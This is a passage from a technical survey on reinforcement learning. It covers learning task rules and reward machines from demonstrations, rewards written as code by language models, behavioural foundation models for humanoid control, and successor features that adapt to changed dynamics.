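3. Find the probability q that random actions would satisfy it.
4. Choose the rule with the highest score.

With n demonstrations, the score is

n × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

if p is at least q, and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that demonstrators produce the same trajectories as a random agent but succeed more often. Each successful trajectory is p/q times as likely as under random actions, and each unsuccessful one is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely.

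Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy a rule. If random actions satisfy it half the time, its score is 3.5. If they satisfy it only 1% of the time, its score is 23, because five random attempts would be very unlikely to all satisfy it. If one demonstration fails this second rule, its score falls to 15.9, so a single mistake need not eliminate the correct rule.

Among rules that fit the demonstrations, stricter ones score higher. The strictest, "produce one of these five trajectories", would score highest but be useless anywhere else, so the list of candidates has to exclude such rules.

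Calculating q is the slow part, so the algorithm uses inclusion between rules to avoid much of it. If every trajectory that satisfies rule 1 also satisfies rule 2, random actions cannot satisfy rule 1 more often than rule 2. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, rule 1 scores at least as high, and the algorithm can skip rule 2. It starts with the strictest rules and works towards looser ones, calculating q only when a rule accepts more demonstrations than each of the rules immediately stricter than it.

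### Recovering the drying rule

In the experiment, the robot already had the rule "always avoid lava, and reach a charging tile". Each of the 930 candidate rules combined this rule with one further requirement built from the four tile colours. Some of these requirements were strange, such as being wet before entering lava.

From five demonstrations, the algorithm recovered exactly the missing rule, which was not to recharge while wet. It took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, about 18% of the total. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues joined the new rule to the old one with "and", and confirmed that the robot could satisfy both.

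The algorithm inferred from the colours that the robot's wetness mattered, whereas the IRL method received wetness as a feature. But the comparison favours rules in another respect, because the experimenters gave the robot its lava rule, while the IRL method had to infer the penalty for lava from demonstrations. The experiment shows that a learned rule can be safely combined with a handwritten one, which is easier than combining two learned rules.

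### Demonstrators who slip

The 2017 method works poorly when actions have random outcomes, because it treats lucky and unlucky outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia corrected this by modelling a soft-optimal demonstrator who cannot foresee the outcomes. This modelled demonstrator is rewarded at the end of an episode if the trajectory satisfies the rule, and the method adjusts how consistently it chooses better actions until its success rate matches the observed one.

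Such a demonstrator's choices depend on the whole history, which again leads to exponential growth. The method uses a binary decision diagram to merge histories that have the same consequences for the rule. The diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length.

In one test, the only demonstration failed because the agent slipped and never reached the charging tile. The new method still rated the correct rule more than three times as likely as the alternatives. The 2017 method ranked it last, below even "no rule".

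Another test used six demonstrations of the full task, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time. The table gives the logarithm of each rule's likelihood relative to having no rule:

| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
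| Recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full rule is about 160,000 times as likely as the next best rule. Yet two of its three parts, each taken alone, explain the demonstrations worse than no rule, so a learner that judged each part separately would have rejected both. An agent can easily combine rules it already has, but it can't always learn the parts of a joint task one at a time from demonstrations of the whole task.

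### Searching without a list of candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia calculated likelihoods for only a few rules that they had chosen, and left open how to find good candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address this for rules in the form of finite automata. An automaton is a diagram of stages in which each event, such as entering water, leads to a next stage, and some stages count as success. There are infinitely many automata, so the algorithm cannot check them all. It repeats three steps:

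1. Propose a small automaton that fits a set of trajectories labelled as successes or failures. The set is empty at first.
2. Predict how a soft-optimal agent would follow this rule, and find where the demonstrators' behaviour is most surprising.
3. Find a trajectory whose label, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising, and add it to the set with the new label.

Suppose the current rule is to recharge and avoid lava, and a demonstrator who slips into water detours to a drying tile. The detour is surprising because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. The algorithm therefore labels the direct route a failure, and the next automaton must include a rule that makes that route fail. The search favors small automata that make the demonstrations likely.

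The algorithm found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds when it was given the lava and charging rule and one incomplete demonstration. In another experiment, it started with two complete demonstrations and no rule, and it still learned that drying must come between water and charging. In both cases it did much better than a method that lists automata by size.

Some of the learned automata differed from the true one on sequences that the demonstrations could not distinguish. Like rewards, rules cannot be learned for situations that never occur. For example, if the environment has no lava, the demonstrations cannot show that the robot should avoid it.

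A written description can fill some of these gaps. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) added a language model, Mixtral, to judge from a description of the task whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable. It could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". When the description omitted the drying rule, the demonstrations could supply it. Allowing "unsure" improved the results, because the model otherwise tended to make up answers. In early trials, asking a language model to write the whole automaton produced seemingly random structures.

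### Reward machines written by language models

The reward machines that skill machines use to track a task's stages are automata that also give rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a reward machine by five components:

- a finite set of stages, including a starting stage, a success stage and a failure stage
- a list of events that the machine can recognise
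- a function that gives the next stage, based on the current stage and the events that have just occurred
- a reward for each change of stage
- the particular stages in which the task starts, succeeds and fails

Adding the current stage to the state gives the agent the record of progress it needs to follow a sequence. The agent also needs a labelling function, which detects events from the environment's state.

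In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the machine, the code for the labelling function and a short description of each stage. Another model criticises the result, and a person can suggest corrections. The agent learns one policy for all the tasks. The policy's inputs include a numerical encoding of the current stage's description. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so practice on one can help with the other.

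The experimenters trained an agent on tasks A and B, then gave it a machine for a new task, C, whose stages resembled stages from A and B. The agent completed C zero-shot, without further training. The paper gives examples of this but no success rate over many combinations. In a separate test with ten tasks trained at once, the agent needed both the machine's rewards and the stage descriptions to perform well.

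The agent uses the rewards to learn its skills, but not to perform C. During C, the machine only tracks the stage, and the policy chooses the actions. The result therefore supports combining policies as much as combining rewards, provided that the policy takes a description of each subtask as input.

The problem of scale also recurs with reward machines. In the robot-arm tasks, the original rewards led to behaviour such as grasping an object without moving it to its destination, so a person had to rescale some of them, although the chosen events were appropriate. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop of stages gives a positive total reward, and if the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. In one machine, picking up a key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the agent cannot gain reward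 by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up.

### Reward functions written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer a reward from demonstrations and write it as a Python program. The model sees examples of expert behaviour and writes several programs. Each program gets a higher fitness score the better it assigns high rewards to expert states and low rewards to other states. The method then samples programs, favouring those with higher scores, shows the model some of the states they rewarded incorrectly, and asks it to revise the programs. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process. It can also train an agent on the best reward and use the agent's behaviour as new negative examples.

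On 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, eight expert trajectories per level were enough to learn a reward that perfectly separated expert states from others. An agent trained on one such reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, against 95% for one trained on the true reward. GAIL, the imitation method described earlier, succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 expert trajectories per task. In these tests, only the last state of each demonstration counted as an expert state, so the program mainly had to detect when the task was complete, which is close to learning a yes-or-no rule.

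As the search continued, the language model built up a library of shared functions. After about ten generations, it wrote far fewer new functions and reused more existing ones, such as one that finds the agent's position. These functions resemble reward features, except a person can read and edit them. Reusing them made it easier to write rewards for demonstrated tasks. Sapora and colleagues did not test whether two learned programs could be combined to specify a task without demonstrations.

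The method was weaker when states contained many numbers. On a simulated humanoid with 17 joints, agents trained on its rewards scored about 5,800 to 5,900, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues consider neural networks better suited to inputs such as raw images.

### Objections to learning rules

Most rule-learning methods need someone to supply a vocabulary of events that the rules can refer to. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer which conditions must always hold, which subtasks the agent must complete, and in what order. Their inferred rules were over 90% similar to the true ones in a synthetic task and a table-setting task. But their method assumes that the possible conditions and subtasks, and ways to detect them, are already known. *STeP* (2026), which also writes temporal rules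 for robots, acknowledges that its fixed vocabulary keeps rules tied to things the robot can reliably do, but prevents it from handling entirely new tasks.

Sensors can miss events even when the vocabulary is right. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) therefore consider every sequence that differs from a recording by at most a given number of errors. They look for the shortest rule that fits at least one of these sequences for each recording, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. Their method needs examples of failure as well as success.

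In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labelling function together with the reward machine, without observing events, stages or rewards. They show that a person need not always supply the vocabulary, but demonstrate this only in grid worlds.

Yes-or-no rules also cannot express graded preferences. In the two-step example, a person who cares somewhat more about task A than task B may prefer the middle route, then L, then R. A rule can accept or reject each route, but it cannot rank all three. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that rules cannot express every reward, such as one for running as fast as possible, but suggest that a rule such as "win the race" can often replace it. If the runner has a 1% chance of losing at every step, finishing in 20 steps gives an 82% chance of winning, compared with 74% for 30 steps,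 so the rule favours speed. This works when delay makes failure more likely, but it does not specify how much extra distance an agent should travel for a cup of coffee.

Two reasonable rules may also be impossible to satisfy together. If the robot starts in water and there is no drying tile, it cannot both recharge and obey the drying rule. Every trajectory then scores 0, so the joined rule gives the robot no reason even to avoid lava. A weighted sum would still rank the trajectories. Someone could tell the robot which rule to give up first, but that adds back a preference between the tasks.

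Finally, the agent still has to plan for a joined rule, as it does for a summed reward. The 2017 experiment showed that the robot could satisfy both rules, but did not train a robot to do so. A planner must track the robot's progress on every rule at once, and in the worst case the number of combined stages is the product of the number of stages in each rule. Ten rules with three stages each could require 59,049 combined stages. Skill machines and policy bases can reduce the work by reusing learned behaviour, but they also have limits. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan that provably satisfies a rule is guaranteed to be correct only if the request was translated correctly, the objects were identified correctly and the model of the robot's actions is accurate. The robot must still carry out the plan successfully.

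## Controllers trained in advance for any reward

With the methods described so far, an agent must plan, train or search through stored policies to turn a combined reward or rule into behaviour. Another family of systems does most of this work before anyone specifies a task. During training, the system learns a very large set of policies, each labelled with a vector (a list of numbers). When someone specifies a reward, a short calculation gives the vector of the policy to run. Researchers often call these systems behavioural foundation models, by analogy with language models that handle many requests without retraining.

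The earlier universal successor features approximators also used one network for all lists of task weights, but they had to be given reward features. The newer systems learn their own features, without seeing any rewards.

### From future states to action values

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the successor measure. For a policy π, it gives the expected discounted number of future visits to any set of states X:

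M^π(X | s, a) = Σ over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ P(the state t + 1 steps later is in X), taking a in s and then following π

Successor features predict the totals of a few chosen quantities, while the successor measure predicts where the agent will be. It therefore gives the action value for any reward r that depends on the state:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ over s′ of M^π(s′ | s, a) r(s′)

with an integral in place of the sum if the states are continuous. In the two-step example, suppose that each way of ending the episode is a state with its own reward. If the agent takes M and then follows the policy for task A, it visits the second junction once and the ending after l once. The value of M under that policy is the sum of the rewards at those two states, whatever they are.

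Storing the successor measure is impractical. With n states and k actions, each policy needs n × k × n numbers, and a humanoid robot has a continuum of states. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, approximate the measure with products of short vectors:

M^{π_z}(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here z is the vector that labels the policy, and ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. The forward vector F describes where policy z goes after taking action a in state s. The backward vector B describes s′ as a destination. Both have d entries, typically a few hundred.

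Putting this approximation into the formula for the action value gives

Q^{π_z}(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = E[B(s) r(s)] and s is drawn from ρ

F does not depend on s′, so it can be moved outside the sum. z_r then contains all the information the agent needs about the reward. To calculate z_r, the agent takes a large sample of states, multiplies each state's backward vector by its reward, and averages the results.

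The system uses vectors of the same kind to label its policies. It trains policy z to choose

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest value of F(s, a, z) · z

For a new reward r, the agent runs the policy labelled z_r. This policy's action values are F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, and it always takes the action with the largest value. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values satisfies Bellman's optimality equation. If the factorization is exact, the policy is therefore optimal for r, even though it was not trained on r.

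Training uses a Bellman equation for the successor measure. The expected visits to X after an action equal the probability that the next state is in X, plus γ times the expected visits from that next state onwards. The system samples many vectors z and adjusts F and B until the predictions for each policy agree with this equation on the observed transitions. At the same time, it trains the policy network to choose actions with a high F · z.

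### What is approximate

With a finite d, the system can represent only some rewards exactly. The learned features φ(s) are the backward vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix, and F contains their successor features. z_r is the weights z for which φ(s) · z comes closest to the reward on average, so any part of the reward that the features cannot express is lost. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the features capture none of the reward, so z_r is zero and contains no information about the task.

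The data also affect the fit, because common states count for more than rare ones. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a point that moves around a ring. Most of the training data came from near the inner edge, and the test rewards formed a square, two circles and a cross. Reconstructing each reward from its vector gave a blurred version that fitted well only where data were plentiful.

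A further approximation arises because one network has to learn good policies for all vectors. Most methods train it on vectors drawn at random from a sphere. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows why this is inefficient. For a random vector of length 1, the variance of the return across policies averages (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d, where the λs measure how much achievable behaviours differ in each direction. If behaviours differ in only ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.5 with 20 dimensions but only 0.04 with 256. Good and bad policies then get nearly the same return for most random vectors, so it is hard to learn which policies are better. Bendib and colleagues instead took the training vectors from recorded behaviour, which improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average.

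### The vector for a sum of rewards

The map from rewards to vectors is linear because an average of sums is the sum of the averages. For two rewards r_A and r_B,

E[B(s)(b r_A(s) + (1 − b) r_B(s))] = b z_A + (1 − b) z_B

An agent that has calculated z_A and z_B can get the vector for any weighted mixture with one multiplication and one addition per entry.

The policies do not combine in this way, and the method does not require them to. In the two-step example, let φ be the two original features, and suppose that training has worked perfectly:

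| Vector z | Route taken by policy z | F for M at the first junction | Value of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | L | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | R | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | M, then m | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The vector in the last row is the average of the two above it, but its forward vector is (0.8, 0.8). Averaging the two forward vectors above it would give (0.45, 0.45) and a value of 0.45 for M. The forward vector differs from that average because the system learned a separate policy for the mixture, and that policy takes m after M. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) did not find this route because neither stored policy took it.

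The method avoids that problem by learning policies in advance for all the mixtures, or for enough of them that the network can generalise to the rest. Training only on vectors from recorded behaviour could leave gaps, because the sum of two such vectors may not resemble anything in the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained their controller on vectors from recorded motions, vectors for reaching single states, and random vectors. Using only recorded motions made the controller worse at maximising rewards, and using only random vectors made it much worse at everything.

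An agent that combines tasks should add their vectors first and then rescale the sum. Many systems rescale every vector to the same length, which does not change the best policy for a single task. But if z_A has length 10 and z_B has length 2, rescaling both before adding them gives task B five times as much weight relative to task A as intended.

The reward for "A and B" is the smaller of the two rewards, and the agent cannot compute its vector from z_A and z_B. If the two rewards are available, the agent can take the smaller one at each sampled state and average as before. Hundreds of learned features give it a better chance of representing the result than two handwritten ones.

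### The vector for a demonstration

A demonstration can supply a vector too. The agent averages the backward vectors of the demonstrated states:

z_demo = (B(s₁) + … + B(s_n))/n

The average of B over the states in a demonstration is the vector z_r for a reward r equal to each state's frequency in the demonstration divided by its frequency in the training data. Substituting this ratio for r in the formula for z_r cancels the training frequencies and leaves this average. The calculation doesn't require the demonstrator's actions. For a single target state, the vector is B of that state.

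Averaging over states ignores their order, so "A, then B" gets the same vector as "B, then A". To copy a movement, these controllers therefore use a sequence of vectors, each averaged over the next few recorded states. Tirinzoni and colleagues' controller followed 83% of the 990 motion recordings held back from training.

Averaging takes much less computation than inverse reinforcement learning, but the demonstrated trajectory may not be the best one for the resulting reward. Bendib and colleagues point this out for a similar formula, which adds up the discounted features along a trajectory and rescales the total to length 1. Of all vectors of that length, this one gives the trajectory the highest score, but another trajectory may score even higher with the same vector. In the two-step example, a demonstrator who takes M and then l collects (0.9, 0), which gives the vector (1, 0). The policy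 for that vector takes L instead of M. Inverse reinforcement learning could find weights such as (−0.5, −0.5), for which no route scores higher than M then l.

Vectors from demonstrations can still be useful parts of a mixture. If one demonstrator takes L and another takes R, the policy for the average of their vectors takes the middle route. The agent maximises this average as a reward, whereas Jain and colleagues' feature-matching method treats the average as a feature total to reproduce.

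As with inferred rewards, the demonstrations do not show how much weight each task should get. A vector's length does not indicate this weight either, because the length depends on which states the demonstration contains.

### A simulated humanoid

Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the plain forward-backward method to a simulated human body with 69 control inputs. It achieved about 10% of the return of TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the researchers trained separately for each reward. It learned only a rough way of standing up and could not stay upright. In a body this complex, random variations in movement rarely produce anything useful.

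They therefore added about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The system converts each recording to a vector. A second network learns to distinguish the states in a recording from the states the policy visits when given that recording's vector, and the policy earns an extra reward for making the two hard to tell apart. This steers training towards human movement but still allows behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

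The resulting controller averaged 61% of TD3's return on 45 rewards, without training on any of them. It did best on locomotion, at 87%, and reached 57% on raising the arms and 16% on a handstand. A larger network raised the overall average to 72%. Calculating a vector and running the policy for a 300-step episode took about 12 seconds. A planner that searched for good actions during the episode scored somewhat higher but needed at least 30 minutes.

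Human observers judged the controller more favorably than these returns suggest. In a comparison with TD3 involving 50 raters, it completed the reward tasks about as often, and the raters found its movements more human-like in 83% of cases, against 4% for TD3.

Nine further tasks each used a weighted average of two rewards, one for walking forward and one for holding the hands at certain heights. These conflict because the arm rewards also favour standing still. The controller averaged 74% of the return of TD3 trained on each combined reward, ranging from 59% to 87%. This average lies between the controller's averages for locomotion and for raising the arms, so combining the rewards caused no obvious extra loss.

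One comparison suggests that the new controller's high return did not come mainly from walking well while ignoring the arms. On the task with both hands at medium height, another zero-shot method walked naturally but held its arms too high, and its average return was 34% of TD3's, compared with 78% for the new controller. The experiment supports summing rewards, but it does not show that combining policies would have done worse, because none of the comparison methods blended a walking policy with an arm-raising policy.

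Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested rewards that joined conditions with "and". One gave 1 if the body moved at walking speed and its left wrist was above 1.2 metres, and 0 otherwise. For yes-or-no conditions like these, multiplying the rewards is the same as taking the smaller one. The controller walked with its left hand up and, in another test, stood with its right foot raised. They showed example movements but gave no scores. When a reward omitted details, the controller seems to have taken them from the recordings. For instance, when the reward specified only high speed, the controller ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings did.

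### Real robots

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They trained the controller in simulation, randomly varying mass, friction and other physical properties so that it would tolerate differences between the simulator and the robot. When they added a reward for raising the arms to one for walking backwards, the robot did both at once. They also combined arm-raising with walking sideways. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The 24 rewards tested in simulation included eight combinations, but the reported average covers all 24 together.

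That average shows how sensitive the calculation of a vector from a reward can be. Li and colleagues compared the controller with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and no random variations in the physics. The practical version was 2.5% worse at following movements but 26% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute the larger drop partly to rewards that are zero for most states, which make small mistakes matter more, and suspect that the varied training data also made the vectors less reliable. For the task of standing still, most samples of states gave a good policy, but a few gave a very poor one.

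The best states to average over also depended on the task. States from motion recordings gave better vectors for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from the controller's own practice worked better for turning, crouching and walking low. The sum rule holds only if the agent calculates both vectors from the same distribution of states, so it isn't obvious which states to use for a mixture of tasks from the two groups.

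Halfway points between vectors also produced recognisable intermediate movements, both in simulation and on the robot. Li and colleagues interpolated between the vectors along the surface of the sphere, which keeps the length constant. Because the two vectors have equal length, their midpoint has the same direction as their sum, so it specifies an equal mixture of the corresponding rewards.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera. The backward vectors describe only the robot's body, while the policy also receives information about the ground. A vector calculated from a reward for walking on flat ground therefore also works on stairs, slopes and scattered blocks, because the policy adjusts the robot's steps. On the real robot, a reward for both forward speed and pelvis height worked on stair-like terrain. As with BFM-Zero, the evidence for rewards is a demonstration. The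 paper's measurements cover following movements: on 994 unseen motions, the robot recovered from pushes in 61% of trials, compared with 17% for an earlier forward-backward controller without terrain information.

The vector preserved the style of a movement better than its progress across the ground, so without extra instructions the robot drifted off course or stepped in place in front of obstacles. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the policy separate inputs for heading and speed. On unseen motions, removing the heading input raised the average heading error from 6.7° to 14.6°. The sum rule does not cover these separate inputs, so adding vectors does not combine the instructions given through them.

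### How much the first guess leaves unachieved

A zero-shot policy may do badly because the system never learned a good policy for the task, or because it learned one but selected a different one. Sikchi and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the policy network unchanged and searching for a vector that selects a better policy. They tested four pre-trained systems on 64 tasks.

LoLA, one of the two search methods, tries several vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each for a limited number of steps, and moves towards the vectors whose policies received more reward. Within 20 episodes, it improved returns by about 10% on the simpler simulated bodies and 40% on the humanoid, so the learned family already contained better policies than the ones calculated from the reward. LoLA has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but difficult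 with a real robot.

The other method, ReLA, avoids such restarts by splitting the action value in two:

Q_r^{π_z}(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z_r + (the value of r(s) − φ(s) · z_r under policy z)

The first term comes from the pre-trained system and covers the part of the reward that its features capture, while a small new network learns the rest. ReLA also found better vectors, though performance sometimes dropped before it improved. Retraining the whole policy network worked far less well, and on the humanoid it quickly destroyed what the controller had learned.

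Further tests showed two causes of the shortfall. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results than searching with the reward reconstructed from z_r, so the features had lost important information about the reward. In some systems, searching with the reconstructed reward also improved results, so the policy labelled z_r was not the best one for that reward.

Asadulaev and colleagues improve the vector without any new interaction. They show that F and B already contain an estimate of how much more often policy z visits each state and action than the training data do:

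w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) W · B(s, a), where W is the average of F over starting states

In this method, the backward vectors describe actions as well as states. Weighting the recorded rewards by w gives an estimate of the policy's return. The method adjusts z to increase this estimate, with penalties for moving z too far from its original value. Across 16 control tasks, the average return rose from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. Most of the gains were small, but one running task improved from 125 to 190. On a harder set of navigation and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose only from 45% to 47%.

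These searches make tasks harder to combine. Before the search, z_A represents task A's reward as well as the features allow. Afterwards, z_A is the vector whose policy gets the most reward on A, and it may represent a quite different reward. If the agent searches separately for A and B and then adds the improved vectors, the sum may not represent the mixture of the two rewards. The agent should instead add the original vectors and run a new search for the mixture, which requires practice or recorded rewards for each new request.

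### One vector for a reward and a policy

In these systems, a vector z specifies a reward, φ(s) · z, and also labels the policy trained to maximise it. Adding two vectors combines their rewards, and the sum immediately identifies a policy. An operator with a list of labelled policies could add the labels without thinking about rewards, so it is hard to maintain that only rewards, and not policies, can be combined.

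Adding labels works because the system trained each policy z to maximise φ(s) · z, which makes the policy halfway between two labels a good compromise between their tasks. If the labels were arbitrary, such as serial numbers, their sum would mean nothing.

A label also contains information that the policy's behaviour does not. The vectors z_A and 10z_A have the same best policy but give different mixtures when added to z_B. This is the same problem of scale that inferred rewards have. It supports a narrow version of the claim, that a weighted mixture is well defined for rewards on a known scale but not for two policies without further information.

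The case that new behaviour takes little computation is stronger here than with the earlier methods, if training in advance is excluded. Wang and colleagues' controller needed 192 million simulated steps, which took about ten hours on eight high-end processors, and it applies to one robot body. Once it is trained, each new weighted mixture takes seconds. On the nine scored combinations, it achieved about three-quarters of the return of a policy trained specifically for each one. Those combinations all used handwritten rewards on known scales. Adding the vectors of two demonstrations is just as easy to calculate, but it would also test whether the averages captured what each demonstrator was trying to do.

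## When the dynamics change or other agents act

Stored successor features and pre-trained controllers make it possible to solve mixtures with little computation because they already contain predictions of what each action leads to. A reward contains no such predictions, so if the floor becomes slippery or a robot picks up a load, it may still describe the task correctly when the stored predictions are wrong.

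### A change at the first junction

Suppose that M in the two-step example now leads to the second junction only half the time, and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. An agent has stored the policies for tasks A and B and the policy for the middle route. All three of its predictions for M are now twice what they should be:

| Stored policy | Stored successor features for M | Correct ones | Stored value on the equal mixture | Correct value |
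|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | (0.9, 0) | (0.45, 0) | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Task B | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Middle route | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The features of each step, the task weights and the predictions for L, R, l, r and m are still correct. The best choice for the equal mixture is now L or R, worth 0.5. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) chooses M because its stored value is 0.8, but M now averages only 0.4. The stored policy for task A would have earned 0.5, so the GPI guarantee, which requires accurate values, no longer holds. An agent that had stored only the policies for A and B would still choose correctly by luck.

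To recover, the agent has to try M repeatedly and update its successor features. It needs to observe where M leads but does not need rewards. Three predictions are wrong here, but in a larger world, predictions would also be wrong at every earlier state from which a stored policy might take M. The library may also need to change. The middle route is now never the best choice for non-negative weights, and in other environments a change could create a worthwhile compromise that no stored policy contains.

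*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studies dynamics that drift continually, such as a simulated body whose mass slowly rises and falls. Chua and colleagues also describe the features and successor features as having to adapt to the drift, while the task weights do not track it. Their agent keeps several linked copies of the successor features, some changing quickly and others slowly. This worked better than stabilising ordinary action values in the same way, and methods that preserved old knowledge beat methods that reset parts of the network to help it learn. Old predictions are therefore worth keeping when the dynamics change gradually and may return to earlier conditions.

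### What a reward keeps and a copied policy loses

If the agent knows the true features, the weights (0.5, 0.5) still describe the equal mixture, and planning with the new dynamics gives L or R. A policy cloned from demonstrations of the mixture before the change still takes M and averages 0.4, because it contains neither the goal nor the new dynamics. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy behaves almost meaninglessly in a new environment. The policies cloned for tasks A and B still work, however, because they take L and R, which remain the best choices for those tasks.

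An inferred reward can fail much as a cloned policy can. Potential shaping doesn't harm weighted mixtures in the old environment, but it can in the new one. One example is the log-policy reward, which is the temperature times the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. At a temperature of 0.1, this reward adds about 0.93 to M for reaching the second junction, and the actions there subtract it again. After the change, half of the episodes end before those actions. The average of the two tasks' log-policy rewards is then −0.54 for L and −0.18 for M, so the agent takes M. The shaping would still cancel if the reward depended on where M led, but the demonstrations never showed M ending an episode.

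Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under certain conditions, a reward inferred from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. For arbitrary changes, their result requires at least two experts who acted under sufficiently different dynamics. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration, because changing a robot's load or a simulator's friction is often cheaper than paying a skilled operator. The learner first goes through all the available dynamics, then repeatedly picks those expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Over n rounds, the loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

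In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the imitation and inverse reinforcement learning baselines, and its learned reward transferred best to unseen dynamics. The method assumes that the features and the demonstrator's temperature are known.

The learned reward therefore still describes the task after the dynamics change, provided that the demonstrations or known features determine it well enough. Successor features depend on the dynamics, so the agent must relearn them before it can again solve new tasks with little computation. An agent with the right reward and outdated successor features initially does no better than one with a copied policy, but it has the right objective to optimise while it relearns.

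### Giving the dynamics their own weights

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, describe each environment's dynamics by a list of weights, like the task weights. They assume that the probability of each transition is also a weighted sum:

P(s′|s, a) = p · f(s, a, s′)

where f is a list of transition features shared by all environments and p is a list of dynamics weights for one environment. For each policy, state and action, the agent stores a table τ with a row for each transition feature and a column for each reward feature. The action value is then

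Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

which means weighting the rows by p and the columns by w, and adding everything up.

In the two-step example, the transition features could describe a world where M always works and one where it always fails. For M followed by the middle-route policy, the table has the rows (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0). When the dynamics weights change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the agent immediately gets the correct features, (0.4, 0.4), and takes L or R.

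This correction is exact only for the first transition. For later transitions, the stored table still reflects the dynamics under which the agent learned it. If the agent had to take M twice to reach the second junction, and each attempt failed half the time, the true value would be 0.2. The formula would give 0.4, because it would use a stored value based on the second attempt always succeeding.

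Nikulski and colleagues extend the bound on GPI's shortfall to cover this error. For stored tasks with reward weights wⱼ, the shortfall is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × [φ_max × min over j of (‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ × (max over j of κⱼ)/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

Here κⱼ bounds the difference in next-state probabilities between the new environment and that of stored task j, on a scale from 0 to 2, and ρ is the error in the learned tables. The first κ term can be small even if only one stored task has similar dynamics. The second depends on the least similar task, because GPI might follow any policy whose value it overestimates. An agent may therefore do better to discard policies learned under very different dynamics. With γ = 0.95, the coefficient of the largest κⱼ is 15,200 × φ_max‖w‖, so a κⱼ of 0.003 already makes the bound on the shortfall larger than the range of possible returns.

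The experiment used a 3 × 4 grid with one good exit and one bad one. The agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.65 to 0.95 and otherwise slipped sideways, and each step carried a penalty between 0.01 and 0.20. The agent trained on the four combinations of a high or low slip probability with a high or low step penalty, and was then tested on 620 combinations without further training.

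| Method | Share of states with the best action | Average error in action values |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Dynamics weights only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Reward weights only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Universal successor features approximator | 86.7% | 0.131 |

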